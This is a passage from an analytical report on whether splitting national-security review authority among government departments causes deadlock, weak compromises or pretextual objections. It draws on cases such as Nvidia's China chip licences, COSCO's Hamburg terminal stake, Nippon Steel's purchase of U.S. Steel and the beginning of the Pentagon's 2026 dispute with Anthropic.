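The TikTok case is weak evidence that dividing authority among agencies causes deadlock. Both courts treat the executive as a single party, and their account doesn't show whether departments disagreed. The delays they document came from litigation, a change of president and a failed negotiation with the company, all of which a single agency would also have faced.

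### Nvidia's H20 and H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the American export limits of 2023, so it could at first sell the chip in China without a licence. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* lists this restriction among the year's achievements, but the policy had changed again by the time the bureau published the report. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences, and in August President Trump confirmed that the company would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December he also allowed sales of the more powerful H200, with a 25% share for the government.

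Disagreement between departments does not explain these reversals well. The government imposed the requirement in April, and the president himself confirmed the terms in August and announced the new policy in December. Applicants had to wait while the policy changed, but even a committee in full agreement would have had to wait. The revenue share added another matter to settle, because neither the 1995 order nor the ordinary licensing procedure provides for one.

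The reported dispute between Commerce and State in February 2026 is different. If the account is right, one department held up sales for at least some weeks after the president had approved them in principle. Escalating the dispute to learn whether he supported the sales in principle would have been of little use, because the departments were arguing over details his decision had left open, such as what the Chinese buyers would have to promise.

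The formal rules gave Commerce a way to break the deadlock, because the Operating Committee's chair could have ruled against State and left it to appeal. Either Commerce preferred a settlement to an open dispute, or State could cause more delay than the written procedure suggests. For example, a department can tell the others that its secretary will take the matter to the White House, which may lead them to negotiate.

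By May 2026, about five months after the president's announcement, Commerce had cleared four Chinese companies to buy up to 272,000 AI chips. The companies may have received fewer, because a licence doesn't oblige anyone to buy. Part of the five months went into the dispute between State and Commerce, but part went into writing the January rule, so not all of the period was deadlock.

### The licence backlog

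Export licensing has slowed generally since 2023, and much of the delay has little to do with disagreement. The bureau finished about 30,500 applications in 2025, roughly a fifth fewer than in fiscal 2023, and the average application took much longer.

| Period | Average processing time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2023 | 38 days | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Calendar year 2024 | 60 days | Bureau of Industry and Security |
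| First half of 2025 | 76 days | Tom's Hardware |
| Calendar year 2025 | 62 days | Bureau of Industry and Security |

The delays seem to have started before the second Trump administration, which critics usually blame by comparing 2025 with 2023. The bureau's own figures suggest that 22 of the 24 extra days had already appeared in 2024, although the bureau has an interest in making its predecessor look slow, and a fiscal year does not match a calendar year exactly. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025) describes a review by the GAO, the audit office of Congress. BIS had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016, although its workload had grown because of new controls on China and Russia and the transfer of responsibility for some firearms from the State Department. BIS officials told the auditors that unpredictable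 budgets discouraged them from planning further ahead.

A policy review was one of two things that made matters worse in 2025. The bureau's acting head wanted to check that licences matched the new administration's priorities, and licensing officers put some applications on hold, according to an industry association cited in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). Bureau employees could not tell companies when the pause would end. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that officers had instructions to suspend all licence processing, and that the pause lasted for months. It cites a person familiar with the matter and photographs of an internal procedures document.

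The other cause was staffing. BIS lost about a fifth of its licensing staff, according to Tom's Hardware. The remaining officers also had harder cases. Licences for AI chips in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates required matching investment in the United States, so officials had to negotiate each one separately. A 43-day government shutdown followed in the autumn. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) likewise attributes the slowdown of 2025 and early 2026 to staff turnover and the shutdown, among other factors.

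Some applicants waited far longer than the averages suggest. In the US-China Business Council's industry survey, *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), companies reported applications pending for one to two years. Most respondents (56%) said comparable licences had taken one to three months before the current administration. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of technology exporters by the think tank CSIS, also found waits much longer than the official average for 2023, although its sample leaned towards semiconductor companies. These applications are probably more sensitive than most, and both surveys rely on firms that want faster approvals.

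In the council's survey, only 30% of respondents thought that BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, while 47% thought so of the other export control agencies, such as the Energy Department and the Pentagon's technology security office. If objections from those agencies were the main cause of delay, one would expect the reverse. The gap is only suggestive, because applicants deal mostly with BIS and may blame it for delays elsewhere. But it fits the reports from early 2025 that applications stalled with Commerce's own licensing officers before any dispute could arise.

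A stricter policy can also look like deadlock from outside. BIS says it granted 16 new licences for companies on the Entity List between April and December 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under the Biden administration. The difference in the length of the two periods is far too small to explain the drop. An applicant who hears nothing for a year may be waiting for departments that cannot agree, for an overworked official, or for a government that has decided to refuse without telling them.

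### Deadlines as a remedy

The usual proposal for preventing deadlock is a deadline after which a dispute automatically moves to a higher level. American export licensing has had this since 1995, with an overall limit of 90 days. In July 2026, a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cited reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely. BIS pointed out that its average of 62 days was well below the limit, but some applications could still have exceeded it.

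The deadlines put more pressure on the reviewing departments than on Commerce, which runs the process. A reviewing department that misses its 30-day deadline loses its say in the case, but Commerce faces no comparable consequence when the 90-day limit passes. At that point the applicant still has no licence, and the case reaches the president only if an official sends it. This difference may partly explain why exporters find the reviewing departments more punctual.

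CFIUS has firmer deadlines. When an investigation ends, the committee has to clear the deal or refer it to the president, unless the companies withdraw. Companies are increasingly getting around this by withdrawing and refiling their notices. A company that faces a likely refusal will usually prefer another round of talks, and the committee can allow one by approving the withdrawal. The extra time can be useful. The committee cleared 15 of the notices filed in 2025 after agreeing on security conditions, and some of those deals might have been prohibited under a rigid cut-off. The deadlines force everyone to review the case every 90 days, but they don't limit the total time.

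TikTok is a harder test. Automatic escalation could not have helped, because the case had already gone to the president in 2020. The 2024 law set a deadline with a severe consequence for missing it, which probably made a sale more likely. But the law depended on a president who was willing to let the app close, and deadlines have little force when officials can ignore them without penalty.

The strongest version of a deadline would grant a licence automatically if the government missed it. Suppose officials run out of time on 100 applications, two of which are dangerous. Automatic approval would allow both dangerous sales, while automatic refusal would block 98 harmless ones. Approval is the better default only if a dangerous sale does less than 49 times as much harm as the loss of a harmless one. That may well be true for ordinary machine parts, but few security officials would accept it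 for the most advanced chips. A department that feared automatic approval could also recommend denial in every case it had not finished reading, which would increase the number of formal disputes.

Deadlines help even less when the delay comes from a lack of staff or settled policy. Moving an application to a more senior committee does not replace a licensing officer who has left, and sending it to the president sooner does not help if the president has not decided what to allow. In such cases, knowing how long applications have been waiting and why would help more. H.R. 8289, a House bill summarised by CongressDocket, would require Commerce to report to Congress every quarter on licence applications, and it includes a 120-day trigger for those without a decision. If the reports gave the age of every pending application and the office holding it, outsiders could tell whether a delay came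 from a disagreement between departments or an unfilled post at Commerce.

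## Whether shared decisions settle on the weakest common position

Departments that avoid deadlock may still agree on too little. If every participant has to consent to a restriction, the one that wants it least can reject anything stronger than it likes, leaving the others to choose between a weak measure and none. Fritz Scharpf's *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988) explains how this can happen, using evidence from West German federalism and the European Community.

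### Scharpf's joint-decision trap

The trap arises when a central government needs the agreement of its member governments to decide, and that agreement has to be unanimous or nearly so. Unanimity need not be a legal requirement. West German states often insisted on near-unanimity where a majority would have been enough, because even those that would have gained from a vote preferred to keep a united front against the federal government.

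The consequences of failing to agree depend on the default outcome. After a failed one-off negotiation, the parties are usually still free to act alone, but in a permanent arrangement the existing joint policy continues. A single member that still likes the policy can then keep it in place long after circumstances have changed. In the recession after 1974, for example, unemployment in some old industrial areas became worse than in many of the rural areas that received regional subsidies. The governments could not agree to redirect the money, so the federal government paid for extra programmes on top of the old ones.

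That result was expensive rather than weak, as was European farm policy. France wanted access to the German food market, and Germany wanted to keep its high farm prices. The compromise gave both countries what they wanted and produced huge surpluses at the expense of consumers and taxpayers. Scharpf therefore goes beyond the complaint that joint decisions are weak and argues that they tend to be worse than what a unitary government with similar resources could achieve. A national education plan came closer to the lowest-common-denominator pattern. It needed the consent of nine of the eleven state premiers, and officials kept weakening it to get that consent until they gave up in 1982.

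One of the two ways out that Scharpf allows is a side payment, which compensates a reluctant participant with something else it wants. The federal government often bought the states' support this way, and its share of total tax revenue fell from 53% in 1970 to 48% in 1983. Side payments work badly when a loss is hard to value, when nobody knows who will suffer it or how large it will be, or when everyone stands to lose. The first two problems are common in security disputes. A defence ministry, for example, cannot easily say what would compensate it for a risk of espionage.

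The other way out is what Scharpf calls problem-solving, in which participants pursue a common goal and keep the question of which policy works best separate from who gains or loses. He considers this style fragile because it requires trust, and participants who come to doubt each other's fairness go back to bargaining for their own interests.

He also limits the theory to lasting arrangements that members cannot easily leave, and he suspects that consensus works better when somebody could impose a decision. The president can do so in the American bodies. Their members are also departments of one government and have no voters of their own, so the trap should be weaker there than among German states. But a superior can correct a weak compromise only if the dispute reaches him and he wants a stronger outcome.

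### COSCO's stake in a Hamburg terminal

The Chinese state shipping company COSCO wanted to buy 35% of Tollerort, one of the port company HHLA's three container terminals in Hamburg. The economy ministry led the security review. In October 2022, German broadcasters reported that six federal ministries opposed the purchase and that Chancellor Olaf Scholz's office supported it, according to The Maritime Executive's *German Gov't Green-Lights COSCO's Hamburg Terminal Stake* (2022). In questions printed in the Bundestag's *Beteiligung des chinesischen Staatsunternehmens COSCO an der Container Terminal Tollerort GmbH*, opposition members of parliament said that the domestic and foreign intelligence services had also advised against the purchase. The economy and foreign ministries were among the opponents, so the dispute did not divide civilian agencies from security agencies.

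The opponents were in the majority, but the purchase would go ahead unless the cabinet agreed to restrict it. Under German law, a full or partial ban requires the consent of the whole federal government, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *German approval of Chinese stake in Hamburg container terminal*. Without a cabinet deal, the purchase of the full 35% would have gone through automatically at the end of October, according to Greek City Times. Ministries that could not get a full ban through the cabinet therefore had to choose between a smaller stake and the original one.

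On 26 October the cabinet limited COSCO to a stake just under 25%. The economy ministry justified the partial ban by citing a threat to public order and safety, DW reported in *Germany agrees on compromise over China port bid* (2022). Rinke and Schwartz (2022) report in *German go-ahead for China's Cosco stake in Hamburg port unleashes protest* that Scholz pushed the decision through against his coalition partners. The foreign ministry wrote a note recording its rejection, and the economy ministry and the four ministries led by the Free Democrats joined it. They argued that the purchase disproportionately expanded China's influence over German and European transport, and that China could exploit it politically in a crisis. The note did not change the deal, but after Reuters saw it the public knew which ministries had disagreed and why, whereas written dissents in CFIUS normally stay secret.

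The compromise removed most of COSCO's formal influence. In written answers to parliament, printed in the Bundestag's *Investitionsbeziehungen mit China* (2022), the government said that COSCO could not appoint a managing director or veto strategic business and staffing decisions. It described the remaining stake as purely financial. The economy ministry had announced that any later increase in the stake would trigger a new review.

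But COSCO still became a part-owner, and HHLA still planned to make Tollerort a "preferred hub" for COSCO's ships. Other shipping lines could use the terminal when it had capacity. A smaller shareholding does little to reduce dependence on COSCO that comes from its traffic. Members of parliament also asked whether COSCO could see sensitive port data. The government classified its answer, so outsiders cannot judge how well the compromise dealt with that risk.

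Whether the result was weak therefore depends on which risk the opponents feared most. They got a lot if they mainly feared Chinese control of the terminal's management, but much less if they feared political pressure in a crisis, the danger the foreign ministry's note had stressed.

The case also fits Scharpf's theory imperfectly. The chancellor was the participant least willing to restrict the deal, and he may have prevailed because he headed the government rather than because everyone had to agree. Under the same rules, a chancellor who shared the six ministries' view would probably have obtained a full ban.

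### Mitigation agreements as compromises

In CFIUS, the usual compromise is a mitigation agreement. The committee adopted measures for 25 of the notices filed in 2025, but it cleared a deal on agreed conditions in only 15 cases. Most of the other measures covered risks during a review, or while companies abandoned or unwound a deal. The table's figures for earlier years come from the law firm Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026).

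| Year | Notices cleared with a mitigation agreement | Share of all notices |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 41 | 14% |
| 2023 | 35 | 15% |
| 2024 | 16 | 8% |
| 2025 | 15 | 7% |

The share halved in 2024, before the present administration took office. The administration wants to stop using open-ended agreements for investors from adversary countries, but Dechert cautions that the data do not show what caused the decline. Fewer agreements do not necessarily mean a laxer review. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, notes that some concerns are too fundamental or too hard to monitor for an agreement to resolve, and that some conditions would cost the companies too much.

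CFIUS lists the conditions it typically sets. Companies may have to keep certain facilities in the United States, separate their computer networks, limit who can see a technology, or guarantee supplies to the government for a fixed period. They may also have to appoint a government-approved security officer or board member and pay for independent audits.

These conditions can work well when departments have different concerns. Suppose a foreign company wants to buy a manufacturer that supplies a part to the Navy and holds data on many Americans. Defense wants guaranteed deliveries, and Justice wants the data to stay in the United States. An agreement can include both conditions, and the buyer may still find the purchase worthwhile. The agreement is then stricter than either department would have asked for alone, so the departments haven't settled on their weakest common position. Between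 them, seven agencies signed the 15 agreements of 2025, which is consistent with this pattern but doesn't show which agency asked for what.

Conditions are more likely to be a weak compromise when departments disagree about a single point. If one department thinks the buyer should have no access to a technology and another sees no problem with full access, "restricted access" may satisfy both without removing the danger. Weak conditions may look as precise as strong ones, so their number and detail are a poor guide to their quality.

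The committee does at least reject some conditions. In 2025, for every five notices it cleared with an agreement, there were about three where the companies abandoned the deal over security concerns or the president prohibited it. The committee must also find that no security concern remains before it clears a deal, but its own members judge that, and outsiders seldom see the agreements. Some agreements may also fail later because nobody monitors them properly. The available evidence suggests that the committee doesn't accept just any conditions it can get, but it cannot show that the 15 agreements were adequate.

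### The opposite prediction: the strictest agency wins

Shared decisions could also be too strict, because an official tends to get more blame for a harmful approval than for a needless refusal. Suppose a deal has a 98% chance of a benefit worth 5 and a 2% chance of damage worth 100. On average the country gains 2.9 from approving it. But if the official takes all the blame for the damage and gets only a fifth of the credit for the benefit, he can expect to lose about 1. He will refuse, and if everyone has to agree, his refusal alone stops the deal.

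The incentive does not affect everyone equally. Officials responsible for trade may get more blame for a lost investment than for a remote security risk. Scholz was a former mayor of Hamburg, the city that owns most of HHLA, and he was due to visit China the week after the cabinet's decision. Refusing COSCO could easily have done him more harm than approving the stake.

The participant happiest with the default can hold out longest, as in the earlier veto-player example, so either prediction can come true.

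| Decision | If nobody agrees | Who can hold out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| COSCO's bid for 35% of Tollerort | The purchase goes through | Supporters of the deal | A stake just under 25%, without control rights |
| CFIUS notices from 2025 with serious concerns | The deal waits, then the president decides | The strictest agency, if it expects the president's support | 15 cleared with agreements, 7 abandoned, 2 prohibited |
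| Licences for Nvidia's H200 | No sale | The strictest department | A delay, then licences for four Chinese companies |

The Hamburg case fits this pattern best. Only the supporters could accept the default outcome, so the opponents settled for a partial ban. In CFIUS, a department that wants tougher conditions has less reason to hold out for them if it expects the president to side with the buyer.

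The H200 licences fit less well with the idea that the strictest department always wins when the default is refusal, because Commerce cleared a sale to Tencent while the Pentagon had the company on its list. The president had already announced that he wanted the sales to go ahead, so a reluctant department had less to gain by holding out. The stricter side may still have had some influence, since Commerce approved only a small part of what Alibaba had requested, but the published data do not show who set that limit.

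CFIUS cleared 67% of its cases in 2025 within the first stage, not counting days lost to funding lapses. This is only weak evidence against the idea that officials prefer to refuse, because most foreign investments probably carry little risk. A fair test would compare similar cases that the same agencies decided under opposite defaults, and the evidence here includes no such comparison. Even so, a government that finds its shared decisions too weak or too strict should look at the default before it changes the membership. Adding a security agency to the German review would not have helped the opponents much, since most of the ministries involved already agreed with them.

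### One responsible minister: Newport Wafer Fab

The United Kingdom's National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives the final decision on a takeover to one minister, originally the business secretary. Other departments can advise, but the minister does not need their agreement. If joint decisions are weak because everyone must consent, this system should produce firmer decisions.

Its best-known early test was Newport Wafer Fab, the country's largest semiconductor manufacturer. On 5 July 2021 Nexperia, a Dutch company with Chinese backing, bought another 86% of the shares and became the sole owner, according to the UK government's *Publication of notice of Final Order* (2022). Boris Johnson, then prime minister, ordered a review (Silicon UK, *UK Government Blocks Newport Wafer Fab Acquisition, Citing National Security*, 2022), but Nexperia kept the factory.

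Business Secretary Kwasi Kwarteng opened a full assessment under the new law on 25 May 2022. He had 30 working days, with a possible extension of 45, according to the UK government's *Newport Wafer Fab acquisition called-in for national security assessment*. He used the extension, and Nexperia then agreed to further ones. On 16 November his successor but one, Grant Shapps, ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the shares. Shapps told the House of Commons that he had followed a "quasi-judicial process", according to Parallel Parliament (2022).

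This result was firmer than the one in Hamburg. Nexperia could keep at most the 14% it had owned before the takeover. According to Evertiq, the company said it had offered to give up the compound semiconductor work that worried officials, and to give the government direct control and a role in managing the factory. These offers resemble the conditions in American mitigation agreements, but Shapps did not accept them. A committee might also have refused them, so having a single decision-maker is only one possible reason for the firmer result. The stakes also differed, because Nexperia had bought a whole company while COSCO wanted a minority share of one terminal.

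The process was slow even with a single decision-maker. The formal assessment took almost six months, longer than the 105 days that CFIUS and the president normally have for the main stages of a case. The law firm Linklaters, in *Newport Wafer Fab*, counts three prime ministers and three business secretaries during the case. Nobody had to wait for departments to agree, but each new minister inherited an undecided case.

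Nexperia owned the whole factory for 16 months before the government told it to sell. Linklaters calls the case the first "lookback" under the Act, meaning a review of a completed deal. The order may therefore owe as much to the new power to review such deals as to a change of mind. But the system also makes changes of mind easier, because a new minister who takes a harder view can act on it without anyone else's consent.

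The German compromise proved more stable. During the review, the companies had repeatedly told the economy ministry that Tollerort's operator did not run critical infrastructure as German law defines it. In early 2023, after the federal cybersecurity office asked HHLA for more details, the government learned that the operator did. Opposition members of parliament argued that a much stricter standard should have applied. The coalition reopened the decision but gave its final approval in May, according to DW's *Germany inks deal with China's COSCO on Hamburg port* (2023). Scholz was still chancellor, which may explain this stability as well as the need for cabinet agreement does. Policy can also change abruptly when several departments share the decision, as it did in the United States on TikTok and Nvidia's chips.

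On this evidence, a single minister can go further than a divided cabinet, but companies have less reason to trust that a decision will last. The late order seriously harmed Nexperia and the factory's more than 500 employees. It may still have been the better decision if the takeover was as dangerous as Shapps concluded. A body that needed everyone's consent to reopen the case might have left the factory with Nexperia, just as the German states kept paying subsidies to the wrong regions.

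## Security objections that serve trade or political aims

A pretextual objection reads like a sincere one, so outsiders have to infer the motive from the circumstances. A trade official may worry about a foreign buyer and also know that a refusal would please a union. Calling the official's objection pretextual is useful only if, without the economic or political aim, the official would not have raised it or would have accepted a compromise.

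### Signs of pretext

A security objection is more likely to be a pretext if the agencies that know most about the alleged danger see none. Other signs are that officials change their stated reason when challenged or refuse a milder remedy without explaining why it would fail, and that competitors or other interested groups lobbied for the refusal.

Each of these also has innocent explanations. Defense officials can tell whether the armed forces buy from a steelmaker, but they may know little about how the railways would cope without it. Officials change their reasons when they learn more. A milder remedy may need inspectors the government doesn't have, as officials argued in the case of TikTok. Companies lobby whenever they stand to gain, including against deals that really are dangerous.

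Some signs of pretext are stronger than others. Suppose one in five security objections is pretextual, and rivals lobby in 80% of those cases but also in 40% of the sincere ones. Out of 100 objections, rivals would lobby in 16 pretextual cases and 32 sincere ones, so learning that they lobbied raises the chance of pretext only from 20% to 33%. If officials change their reasons in half of the pretextual cases and a tenth of the sincere ones, a change of reasons raises it to 56%. Both signs together would raise it to 71% if they were independent, but they probably aren't, because a politically prominent case attracts more lobbyists and also makes officials explain themselves more often, which gives them more chances to change their reasons.

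Classified evidence makes all four signs harder to establish. In CFIUS cases, outsiders learn only from leaks which agencies saw a danger, and leakers usually favour one side. Outsiders cannot tell whether a government has changed its reasons if it never gives any, and a government that does change them may cite new intelligence that it cannot release. Officials can also say that a secret report explains why a milder remedy would fail. Lobbying is easier to document, but the secret file might show that the official would have refused anyway. Secrecy also harms honest officials, who cannot clear themselves by publishing what they know.

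### Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel

Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed in December 2023 to buy U.S. Steel for nearly $15 billion. President Biden publicly opposed the deal from March 2024, calling it "vital" that the company remain in domestic ownership (Boak, Levy and Khalil, 2024, *Biden will decide whether US Steel can be sold*). The United Steelworkers union supported him, and Donald Trump also promised to oppose the sale. Pennsylvania, where U.S. Steel has its headquarters, was a prime battleground in the 2024 presidential election. On 23 December 2024 CFIUS told Biden that its members could not agree whether the purchase endangered national security. He blocked it on 3 January 2025.

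Linklaters' *Biden Blocks Nippon Steel-US Steel* (2025) summarises press accounts of a split in the committee. Trade Representative Katherine Tai reportedly led the opposition, and later reports said Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm and White House advisers with no direct part in CFIUS reviews also opposed the deal. Defense, Justice, State and the Treasury reportedly did not share the objections. This split differs from the usual expectation that security agencies object and economic agencies approve. A US official told the Associated Press that some agencies doubted that a Japanese purchase created any security risk. These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and the committee's report to Biden remains confidential.

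The government based its case on supply chains. The country needs steel for transport, construction and energy, and a foreign owner might let American mills decline if its plants elsewhere were more profitable. In an August 2024 letter to the companies, obtained by Reuters, CFIUS also warned that Nippon Steel might be less willing than an American owner to seek tariffs on cheap imports. Biden could legally make this argument, because he had told the committee in 2022 to give more weight to supply chains, and the statute lets it consider any other factor that it or the president finds appropriate. The argument also has some force, because a closed steel mill is slow and expensive to reopen, and a country might discover a shortage only during a war.

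However, the government explained little about why this buyer was dangerous. Linklaters found no apparent federal contracts with U.S. Steel in several years of spending data. Nippon Steel already had factories in six American states, and Japan is an ally. Biden's order stated that Nippon Steel might act against national security, but did not explain how or why, or how serious the consequences would be if production moved abroad. The refusal also carried a risk to steelmaking, since U.S. Steel would lose the investment that Nippon had promised for its ageing mills.

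A milder remedy was available, but the companies offered its most relevant part very late. They had proposed four draft security agreements, and on 30 December, after the committee had reported to the president, they added a government veto over cuts in U.S. Steel's production capacity. The veto would have lasted only ten years. Linklaters points out that such a limit suits a buyer who needs time to find another supplier. It does much less for a government worried about an industry's long-term survival. The late timing and the ten-year limit make the refusal of this offer weaker evidence of pretext.

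Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel sued the rival steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs and the Steelworkers union, accusing them of illegal, coordinated efforts to stop the purchase. Cleveland-Cliffs had tried to buy U.S. Steel in 2023. The lawsuit's claims were allegations, and the interests of a competitor or a union do not show what Tai or Granholm believed.

The decision is hard to explain by electoral motives alone, because it came two months after the election and Biden had withdrawn from the race the previous summer. Linklaters notes, however, that other Pennsylvania politicians who had supported his position still faced elections and would have been embarrassed by a reversal. The best evidence of a political motive is that Biden announced his conclusion nine months before the committee finished its review. The early announcement suggests that the review had little chance of changing his mind, though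 it does not show that his concern about steel capacity was insincere.

President Trump ordered a second review in April 2025, which also ended in a split. Troy reports in *National security panel split on risks of U.S. Steel deal* that an unnamed White House official told Reuters the agencies were not unanimous, but that most believed conditions could probably deal with any risks. Troy comments that the divided panel gave Trump grounds for whichever decision he preferred. Nippon Steel had meanwhile raised its investment promise to $14 billion, about ten times its original offer.

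In June 2025 Trump allowed the purchase on condition that the companies sign a security agreement. The government received a "golden share", a single share that carries special vetoes instead of a normal ownership stake. U.S. Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, transfer production or jobs abroad, or reduce the promised investment, and it also faces restrictions on closing plants. The Commerce secretary described the share as perpetual, unlike the companies' December offer, which was weakened by a time limit.

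The approval may mean that conditions would have been enough all along, so the prohibition had served some other purpose. It may instead mean that the government got better conditions by refusing the first offer, in which case Biden's block had some value as a bargaining move, although he had not presented it as one.

It is also difficult to tell which of the new terms protect security and which protect jobs. Money for a new furnace reduces the danger if the danger is a decline in steelmaking, but it benefits Pennsylvania whether or not any danger exists. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had used its new powers to stop U.S. Steel from ending steel slab processing at a plant in Illinois. Under a wide definition of national security, such a decision can be defended as security policy, and it is almost impossible to prove that security was a pretext.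 The government's share of Nvidia's revenue from China is harder to defend as security policy, because the payment does not make the chips any less useful to a foreign army.

### Which departments make which arguments

In January 2020 the Pentagon sided with industry in a dispute over a Commerce Department plan to tighten export controls on Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephones and network equipment. Commerce had placed Huawei on the Entity List the previous year, but foreign factories could still sell it most goods without an American licence if controlled American parts and technology made up no more than 25% of the value. Commerce wanted to lower the limit to 10%, so a $100 device with $15 of controlled American parts would have needed a licence.

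The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce withdrew the proposal after the Defense Department objected. Defense officials feared that American chipmakers would lose revenue they needed for research. Foreign manufacturers could also switch to non-American parts, which would hurt only the American suppliers and leave Huawei's supplies intact.

Defense's argument was economic, but it was not necessarily a pretext. The armed forces depend on technology that these companies develop, so lost research could harm the military years later. Commerce officials could reply that sales to Huawei immediately strengthened a company they regarded as a threat. In May 2020 Commerce tightened the rules in another way, by covering chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment or software.

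The pattern across cases is irregular.

| Decision | Departments that reportedly wanted more restriction | Departments that reportedly resisted or did not share the concern | Main argument for the less restrictive side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's suppliers, January 2020 | Commerce | Defense | Chipmakers need the revenue for research |
| Nippon Steel, December 2024 | Trade representative, Energy | Defense, Justice, State, Treasury | An ally's company poses little or no security risk |
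| Conditions for Nvidia's H200, February 2026 | State | Commerce | The president had approved sales in principle |
| Listing of Megaspeed, 2026 | Treasury, State, Defense | Commerce | Tighter controls could start a trade war |

Commerce and Defense have each been on both sides of these disputes. Officials defend what their department is responsible for, which may be a supplier, an alliance or a negotiation as well as a secret. The labels "civilian" and "security" are also loose, since the Energy Department both promotes energy supply and maintains nuclear warheads. A rule giving security agencies the final word, meant to stop officials from using security as a pretext for economic aims, would have helped Huawei in January 2020 and would probably have favoured Nippon in the steel case.

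These four well-known disputes show that a department's name is poor evidence of its motive. They are not a fair sample, because journalists are more likely to report a department that acts out of character. It is more useful to ask whether the department has expertise in the danger it describes. The trade representative's office knows a great deal about import competition, which was part of the case against Nippon Steel, but has no special knowledge of military supply.

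### Dubai Ports World

Political pressure can also defeat a deal that every department has accepted. In January 2006 CFIUS cleared Dubai Ports World, a port operator owned by the government of Dubai, to buy the British company P&O, which ran terminals in several large American ports. The Department of Homeland Security had requested and received written assurances on security, and the committee closed the case without a full investigation.

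Members of Congress from both parties criticized the decision in February, less than five years after the attacks of September 2001. President George W. Bush defended the deal and threatened to veto any law against it. On 8 March the House Appropriations Committee voted 62–2 to block the deal. The next day, Dubai Ports World announced that it would give up the American operations, which it later sold to an arm of the insurer AIG.

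Several facts suggest that the security objections were a pretext, though others weaken that case. The responsible agencies had found the risk acceptable, the company had agreed to conditions, and a Miami business in a dispute with P&O had lobbied Congress against the purchase. But in an assessment that became public during the dispute, the Coast Guard had warned of gaps in the intelligence about the companies. The Coast Guard said that it had later resolved its concerns, but members of Congress could reasonably ask how carefully the committee had reviewed the purchase.

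Many of them probably feared a backlash from voters more than they feared the buyer. A politician who passes on the public's sincere fear has a political motive, but that differs from inventing a danger to protect a competitor. In the steel case, a split committee left the president free to choose. Here the deal failed even though the departments agreed and the president supported them.

The following year Congress made a full investigation the default for deals that put a foreign government in control. This made it harder for lower-level officials to clear such deals quietly. It could not prevent a later political campaign against a deal, though a company that has passed a fuller review may find it easier to defend itself.

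### Statistical evidence on economic motives

Judging how common economic motives are requires looking beyond prominent cases. In *The Political Economy of Inward FDI*, Tingley, Xu, Chilton and Milner (2015) studied several hundred attempts by Chinese companies to buy American ones between 1999 and 2014. They used regressions to compare the deals that met political opposition with the rest. Opposition was more likely in industries sensitive for national security, in industries in economic distress, and in industries where China restricted American investors.

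The pattern for sensitive industries is consistent with opponents being sincere. Retaliation for Chinese restrictions is a trade motive. Economic distress is ambiguous, because a government may worry about the survival of a struggling industry for the reasons Biden gave about steel. The study also measures public opposition, mostly by politicians, rather than decisions inside CFIUS, which can clear a deal that politicians oppose or stop one that they haven't noticed.

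Dinc and Erel (2013), in *Economic Nationalism in Mergers and Acquisitions*, studied large takeover bids from 1997 to 2006 in the fifteen countries that then made up most of the European Union. They used press reports to record whether each government supported the bid, opposed it or stayed neutral. Governments preferred domestic buyers to foreign ones, more strongly where far-right parties were strong and the government was weak. Government opposition made bids less likely to succeed and discouraged later foreign bids in the same country.

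Security is an unlikely explanation for much of this, since many of the foreign bidders came from other European countries. But the governments did not always claim a security reason, and when they objected on openly protectionist grounds, they were not using security as a pretext. The sample covers large companies, whose fate matters more to voters. Most European countries have also since adopted or widened their security screening laws.

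Together, the studies make it likely that economic interests influence political opposition to foreign takeovers, but they cannot show how often a department's objection inside a committee is a pretext. Measuring that would require each member's position on each deal, including the deals that went through, and CFIUS keeps this information secret. Counting blocked deals would not help much, because companies avoid purchases they expect politicians to attack.

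### What courts will examine

The leading American case is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four small wind farm projects in Oregon in 2012. The projects were in or near airspace that the Navy used for training, and President Obama ordered Ralls to give them up. The D.C. Circuit held that the government had deprived the company of property without due process. Ralls was entitled to know about the action against it, see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to respond.

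The ruling did not give Ralls access to classified material or require judges to decide whether the wind farms were dangerous. Courts still could not review the president's decision or findings. A company can therefore object that it had no chance to respond, but it is much harder for it to challenge the president's reason as false. An official with a hidden motive could follow the *Ralls* procedure fully by disclosing a few unclassified documents, accepting a reply and then blocking the deal.

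Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel argued in court that public statements by Biden and his officials had corrupted the review, so that the committee's procedure was not a real hearing. They also claimed that Biden had acted on political rather than security grounds. The law firm Linklaters considered the second claim harder to win because the law lets a president define security broadly. Trump approved the purchase before the court could decide either claim, so it remains unclear whether a president's early promise to block a deal can make the later review unlawful.

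### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Judges looked more closely at motive in a 2026 dispute over a decision the Pentagon made alone. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, had supplied the Pentagon since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

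On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to his demands. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services as a company essential to national security. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and told defence contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to the military. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

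The Pentagon relied on two statutes, which led to separate cases in California and Washington, D.C., with opposite results. Both cases concern events before the June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models.

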